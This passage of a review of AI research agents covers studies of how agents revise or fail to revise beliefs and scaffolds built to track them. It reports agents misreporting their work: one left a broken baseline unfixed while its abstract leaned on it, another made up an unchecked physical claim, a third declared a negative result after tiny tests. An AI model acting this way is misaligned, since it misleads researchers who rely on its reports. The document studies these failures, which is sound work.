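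In one of these runs, an agent was forecasting the energy that heating and cooling systems would need. It found that the baseline it was comparing its method with was broken. It could have fixed the baseline with one line of code, but left it unchanged and opened its abstract with a claim that depended on the comparison. The agent had already noticed the false assumption, and the affected claim was in its own abstract, so the first two steps took almost no effort.

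An AI judge labelled all 800 runs. Human experts also labelled 50 of them, and the judge's agreement with the experts was 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Fei and colleagues treat the category that includes unrevised conclusions as less certain than the others, because the experts found such cases harder to judge. The setup may also have raised the 82.5%, because an agent that has to review its own report will usually list some flaws, and a judge may consider one of them critical when a scientist would have accepted a caveat.

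Agents may scrutinise other people's claims more strictly than their own. In *Position*, Eulig (2026) had agents look for a way to distinguish muons from electrons by when their light reaches a detector in simulated ice. In four of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and three of eight with two Gemini 2.5 models, the result held up when Eulig recomputed it, but the agent's own data contradicted its physical explanation.

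The instructions for five of the Claude runs included a false statement, that electrons deliver a larger share of their light in the first instant. All five agents tested this, found the opposite, and said so. One of them then chose a different measure, the spread of the arrival times, and defended it by claiming that the muons' path alone spreads their light over 10 to 15 nanoseconds. The agent had made up this claim and did not check it. Its own table gave a spread of 6.7 nanoseconds at a distance of ten metres, barely more than for electrons.

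Eulig classified all the runs alone and after the fact. He presents them as proof that the failure exists and doesn't estimate how common it is. The models are also old. Still, the example is a reason not to assume that an agent that responds well to a planted falsehood will treat its own earlier claims the same way.

### Giving up ideas too early

An agent can also drop an idea too soon and never return to it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), two agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 each received the central question of an unpublished AI paper, six days, and $3,000 to spend on the model. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

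Both agents started with hypotheses that the authors found reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents then rejected their most ambitious hypotheses after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. One agent was supposed to design a method for detecting shifts in the data given to a certain type of model. It ruled out all six approaches it considered within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left, and spent the rest of the project on a paper arguing that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original study, called the step from a few failed attempts to that conclusion "a huge leap".

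The argument assumed that the small tests were good enough to rule out the six approaches. AI reviewers raised objections over ten rounds of revision, including that six hand-designed measures couldn't establish a general negative. The agent added caveats and narrowed its claims, but it didn't give any of the six approaches a stronger test. In the cell-line example, this would be like softening the wording of C2 without changing the work behind it.

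Kirgis and colleagues found that in both runs the agents reran individual experiments and added checks when a reviewer complained, but never abandoned the overall approach and started again. The team calls this local backtracking without project-level backtracking.

The agents could revise a claim when a new result bore on it directly. In the other run, on the personalities that language models adopt, the agent gave a rival method the same training budget as its own. The result overturned the paper's main claim, and the agent dropped it. The agent with the six approaches saw a replication that seemed to reverse its negative finding, but it checked the statistics before changing anything and found an error in them. Both responses were sound, but each concerned a claim that the agent was working on at the time, whereas the decisions it failed to revisit were days old.

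Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written both. The agents also had to produce a paper, which may have pushed them towards negative results. The team repeated the data-shift project with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold and saw most of the same failures, including tests that were too small. In the original scaffold, both agents could have started afresh by creating subagents that knew nothing of the failed attempts. They used subagents routinely for other work but rarely for this.

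## Research agents built to track their beliefs

The agents in these studies kept their beliefs in ordinary text, scattered across notes and logs. Several teams have built scaffolds that make an agent record what it believes, how strongly, and on what evidence. They mostly tested these scaffolds on problems where the agent must discover a hidden rule by experiment, so the results show whether such records help an agent find the right answer. Whether the records would also help it reopen an old conclusion depends largely on whether they link each conclusion to other conclusions or only to its own evidence.

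### A register of hypotheses

Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, present the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, a set of tools that an agent uses to keep a register of its hypotheses. When the agent proposes a hypothesis, it states the probability that the hypothesis is true. Each time it attaches evidence, it states a new probability, and the register stores the change, the agent's reason, and the identifier of the evidence. The agent can mark a hypothesis as supported only at 0.8 or above and as refuted only at 0.2 or below. If it can't test a hypothesis further, it marks it as dormant. The register never deletes an entry, so a reader can follow every hypothesis from proposal to verdict.

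The software enforces these rules, but the agent chooses the probabilities without a formula and certifies its own calculations as trustworthy. An agent that wrongly trusted its plate reader (A2) would probably certify the growth readings too.

In the experiments, the agent had to explain which crystal structures a fixed computer model of atomic forces favours. One task concerned oxides in which two metals share the same kind of site and may alternate in a regular pattern. The agent proposed that differences in size and bonding could produce this pattern even when the two metals have the same charge, and gave the idea a probability of 0.45. Two tests raised this to 0.83, and the agent later merged the hypothesis into its final rule. Another hypothesis, based on a textbook electronic effect, fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The agent refined it, but the new version also fell, from 0.58 to 0.18.

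Takahara and Mizoguchi count a belief as flipped when it crosses 0.5 between proposal and verdict, as the first one did. Such a flip is ordinary learning from a test. They report no case of the agent reopening a settled hypothesis, and they treat "supported", "refuted" and "dormant" as final states. Every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended as supported. They point out that the agent may have chosen those hypotheses well, or may not have tested them severely enough.

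Takahara and Mizoguchi also ran a planning agent three times, with the same model (GPT-5.5) and computing tools. It spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. The contrast partly reflects how updates were counted. With the protocol, a belief update is a tool call, which the analysis counts automatically. The planning agent had no such tool, so its updates counted only if a language model recognised them in its free text. They also don't compare how often the two agents' explanations were right. They do show that a capable model will keep such a register when given the tools. Weaker models were less reliable. GPT-5.4-mini left 36% of its hypotheses unresolved, and in one run GPT-4.1 did calculations without attaching the results to any hypothesis.

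The register links hypotheses to the ones they came from. Merged hypotheses started at an average probability of 0.81, above the threshold for support, so the agent must have drawn confidence from their parents. But a hypothesis's probability changes only when the agent attaches evidence to that hypothesis. If someone discredited the two tests behind the size-and-bonding idea, the final rule would keep its probability until the agent chose to revisit it.

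### Causal models that must fit every experiment

In *EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes its beliefs as structural causal models, which specify which variables affect which others, an equation for each effect, and the numbers in the equations. The agent keeps several rival models, six in the standard version. In each round, it picks the experiment on which their predictions differ most and records each model's prediction before running it.

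When a prediction fails, the agent first writes a correction rule, a short statement of the pattern the model missed. Then it makes the smallest edit to the model that would account for the pattern, changing a number or an equation if that is enough, and adding or removing a cause only if it isn't. This amounts to an entrenchment ranking in which the agent changes the model's structure last. Finally, the agent checks what the revised model would have predicted in every earlier experiment, and rejects a revision that fixes the latest failure but contradicts older results.

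In one simulated world, for example, the surviving force laws agreed at long range, but their predictions differed by a factor of 2.4 at a distance of 0.01, so the agent ran a test at that distance. It then replaced the distance r in the equation with √(r² + ε²), which makes a difference only when r is very small, and did not change the rest of the law.

An example closer to a real reversal comes from a simulated gene network. After four observations, the agent favoured a model in which gene A activates genes B and C, and B also activates C. It then ran experiments in which this model disagreed strongly with a rival where B represses C. With B high, the measured signal was 1.6, while the favoured model predicted 6.7 and the rival 0.6. With B low, the signal was 115, against predictions of 25 and 78. After 16 observations, the agent switched to a model in which B represses C. Both network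 types were on its list of candidates from the start, so it didn't have to invent the alternative.

With GPT-5.6-Luna, EvoSCM recovered 77% of such networks exactly, compared with 19% for the basic agent. In simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of motion, it raised GPT-5.5's single-attempt success rate from 7% to 56% while using about a quarter fewer experimental episodes. Zhao and colleagues then removed parts of the system and had a language model grade the agent's explanations of these worlds.

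| Version | Explanation score |
|---|---|
| Full EvoSCM | 75% |
| Free rewriting of the model instead of small edits | 71% |
| No check against earlier experiments or for consistency | 67% |
| One model at a time instead of six | 63% |
| Hypotheses in plain text instead of causal models | 48% |
| Experiments chosen at random | 47% |
| Basic agent | 52% |

The parts of EvoSCM that most resemble belief revision are its small edits, which added four points, and its check on revised models, which added eight. The formal models and the choice of experiments mattered much more, so EvoSCM's large lead over the basic agent is only modest evidence that careful revision helps.

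The check against earlier results also depends on those results being sound. The agent can edit the model but cannot mark an observation as doubtful. If the growth readings in the cell-line project were wrongly recorded as results for breast tumour cells, the check would reject any revised model that failed to fit them, including a correct one. Zhao and colleagues tested the system only in simulations, which had no mislabelled samples.

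Inside a single causal model, a change reaches distant conclusions because the agent computes its predictions from the whole model. If B turns out to repress C, the prediction for anything C affects changes as well. But the arrows represent causes in the world, not reasons for beliefs. A plan to develop a drug against B would be outside the model, so nothing would link it to the revised arrow.

### Carrying old results forward

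*Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026) modifies AutoDiscovery, a system that searches datasets for surprising findings. A language model rates how likely each hypothesis is, from 0 to 1, before and after a test, and a shift of at least 0.3 counts as a surprise. The original system made the first rating without using earlier results, so it could count nearly the same finding as a surprise repeatedly. The new version stores every tested hypothesis with its result, and the model reads the 25 most similar ones before rating a new hypothesis.

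In searches of 200 hypotheses, this reduced the number of surprises from about 85 to 53, a net drop of 37%. The old results removed about half of the original surprises but also created some new ones. Experts in neuroscience and social science broadly supported the idea. They judged that earlier results were informative about 21 of 76 findings that the original system had counted as surprising.

Agarwal and colleagues then changed the search to skip any hypothesis for which reading the old results shifts the model's first rating by more than 0.2, because the outcome is then largely predictable. The new search also avoids duplicates and prioritizes hypotheses unlike the earlier ones. By the new measure, it found 31% more surprises across 500 experiments than the original search, and 13% more than the original search with duplicates removed.

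This saves effort as long as the old results are sound. If one of them is wrong, the same filter can lead the agent to skip the experiment that would reveal the error. Suppose the record includes the result that the compound halves the growth of breast cancer cells, and the agent is considering a test in a second line of breast tumour cells. The model might rate the chance of success at 0.1 without the record and 0.6 with it. The shift is 0.5, so the agent skips the replication, which could have revealed the problem with the first cells or given C2 independent support. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their method may suppress hypotheses worth revisiting.

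The method also never revisits an old verdict in light of a new result, although old results do affect the rating of a new hypothesis.

### Rechecking every hypothesis after every experiment

EpiCompass, which Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) present in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, revisits its old conclusions. It stores a tree of hypotheses, all the experiments so far, and a label (support, conflict or neutral) for each pairing of hypothesis and experiment. After each new experiment, the system runs every hypothesis on all the accumulated experiments and updates the labels. The agent then redistributes its belief among the hypotheses. The system also tests each new hypothesis on all the old experiments. When the agent first submits an answer, it sees the whole tree and may revise the answer or run more tests.

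Rechecking everything is practical here because each hypothesis is a formula that a computer can evaluate quickly, unlike a judgement such as C2.

Yu and colleagues measured how often an agent recognises conflicting evidence but keeps its belief. They tested Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on NewtonBench, in which agents discover altered laws of physics. This failure occurred in 15.7% of runs with an ordinary agent and 9.5% with EpiCompass, or about 38 and 23 runs out of 243. Accuracy also rose with EpiCompass, and the team removed its parts one after another to see where the gain came from.

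| Version | Correct laws, physics | Correct laws, enzyme reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Full EpiCompass | 60.9% | 79.0% |
| Without belief updates | 57.7% | 67.9% |
| Also without the final check | 54.6% | 64.2% |
| Also without a choice among candidate hypotheses | 47.8% | 64.2% |

Belief updates account for most of the gain on enzyme reactions but only about a quarter of it on physics. On a third test, with simulated particles, removing belief updates made almost no difference to the prediction error. The order in which parts are removed can affect such figures, but the benefit of tracking beliefs seems to vary a lot between problems.

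EpiCompass treats its hypotheses as competing, with beliefs that add up to 1, which suits a search for one hidden law. In the cell-line example, C1 (the compound halves the growth of these cells) and C5 (breast tumours carry its target) can both be true, but they couldn't both have a belief above 50%. The tree records which hypothesis modifies which, but not when one conclusion serves as a premise for another. Even without such links, if an experiment proved faulty, someone could delete it and let the system recompute every label. Yu and colleagues don't report trying this.

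### A reviewer without the project's history

*AutoResearch* (2026), from the company EvoMap, describes a different remedy. A separate agent reviews the work using the hypothesis, the plan, the results and the criteria for success, but not the reasoning of the agent that produced them. If the reviewer doesn't pass the work, the system has to diagnose the problem, revise the work or run it again. This design fits Sun and colleagues' finding that models judged research decisions worse with the project record than without it.

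In one project, the system had to time a matrix multiplication. The first runs were fast and accurate but failed a requirement that the timings vary by less than 20%. The system traced the problem to a false assumption: the agent had mistaken processor time for elapsed time on a multithreaded job. It corrected the method, repeated the runs and got a stable 3.4 milliseconds. The agent did revisit a result after the assumption behind it fell, but only after the timings exceeded a limit set in advance, which a reviewer with the full history could also have applied.

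The team's audit found four problems in its own system's work on this project, compared with five to eight for each of four rival systems. In an image-search project, it found five, compared with 11 to 27 for the rivals. The systems differ in many ways, and the team didn't test its own system without the fresh reviewer, so the reviewer's contribution is unknown.

Reviewing the cell-line project without its history can help an agent notice a false assumption, but it makes the consequences harder to trace. A fresh reviewer might ask how anyone knows that the cells come from a breast tumour, a question the original agent may have stopped asking weeks ago. But if the plan says "breast tumour cells" and the files contain neither the supplier's label nor a DNA test, the reviewer can't check. It also doesn't know which alternatives have already been ruled out, so it may reopen questions needlessly.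 And if it does discover that A1 is false, it can't tell that the mouse plan depends on A1 unless someone has recorded the connection.

### Links from one conclusion to the next

To trace a failed assumption to a conclusion two steps away, an agent needs a record that links each step. *EviGraph* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) stores a project as a graph that runs from a problem to a gap in existing research, then to a hypothesis, an experiment, a finding and a claim. When the system finds a weak point, it repairs that point and regenerates everything that depends on it.

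In one run on text classification, the research gap was about needlessly complicated classifiers, but the hypothesis was about patterns in a model's attention. The experiment had run without errors, so a system that only checked whether each stage had finished would have continued. EviGraph rewrote the hypothesis, then redid the experiment, the finding and the claim in that order, and left the rest of the graph unchanged. It undoes any repair that breaks a previously valid chain of evidence or increases the number of weak points. This rule protects sound conclusions but could also undo a repair that correctly exposed two further problems.

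In the final papers, 38% of claims could be traced to evidence from the project, up from 27% for the best rival. Ren and colleagues consider these low figures conservative because the count includes broad claims that are hard to trace. They did not test EviGraph with parts removed, so the gain may not come from the links. The graph also has no links from claims to later work that relies on them. If the agent used C2 as a premise for the mouse study, EviGraph could not record that, and a repair to C2 would not lead to an update of the study.

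*CausalSmith* (Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) describes a system that records how its conclusions depend on one another. The system proves theorems about causal inference, the study of how to estimate the effects of interventions, and stores each result as a graph linking assumptions, definitions, lemmas and theorems. A typical graph has around a hundred statements and a few hundred links. When a statement changes, the system marks everything that depends on it as unreviewed and checks it again, which is almost exactly what reopening a conclusion means. Before the system accepts a result, two models also recheck the whole graph, including the parts that recent changes did not affect. This should catch some errors that the system would otherwise miss because a link was not recorded.

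*EULER* (2026) describes a similar rule for a system that carries a mathematical problem into another field and brings the answer back. If the step that brings the answer back fails, the system withdraws the conclusions that relied on it but keeps the theorems it proved in the other field. It records why it made each withdrawal and what the withdrawal affected, and a later repair doesn't overwrite that record.

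Both systems work in mathematics, where a proof has to use its premises explicitly. The written claim can still differ from the formal one. In one CausalSmith run, the model altered a hypothesis, so the program verified a weaker theorem than the paper stated. Tan and Syrgkanis therefore compare each formal statement with its intended meaning. An agent that interprets cell experiments would need a similar check on its links, but it would have no program to verify its inferences.

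### How much the scaffold matters

These gains don't necessarily contradict Ríos-García and colleagues, who found that the choice of scaffold explained only 1.5% of the variance in task success. Their two general-purpose scaffolds performed alike, but other scaffolds could still help.

EvoSCM's results suggest that a specialised scaffold can matter as much as a newer model on suitable problems. In the simulated worlds, replacing GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6-Sol raised the basic agent's single-attempt success rate from 7% to 35%, while adding EvoSCM to GPT-5.5 raised it to 56%. With the newer model, though, EvoSCM added only nine points. Similarly, EpiCompass added about 15 points on enzyme reactions for two models but only two points for Gemini-3.7-Flash, which got 88% right without it. Some of the benefit may therefore disappear as models improve, at least on problems of this difficulty.

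None of these experiments removed an assumption after an agent had built a chain of conclusions on it and then recorded which conclusions the agent reopened. Wang and colleagues' test of Tether came closest, but the conclusions in that test were pass-or-fail checks that a tool could settle at once.
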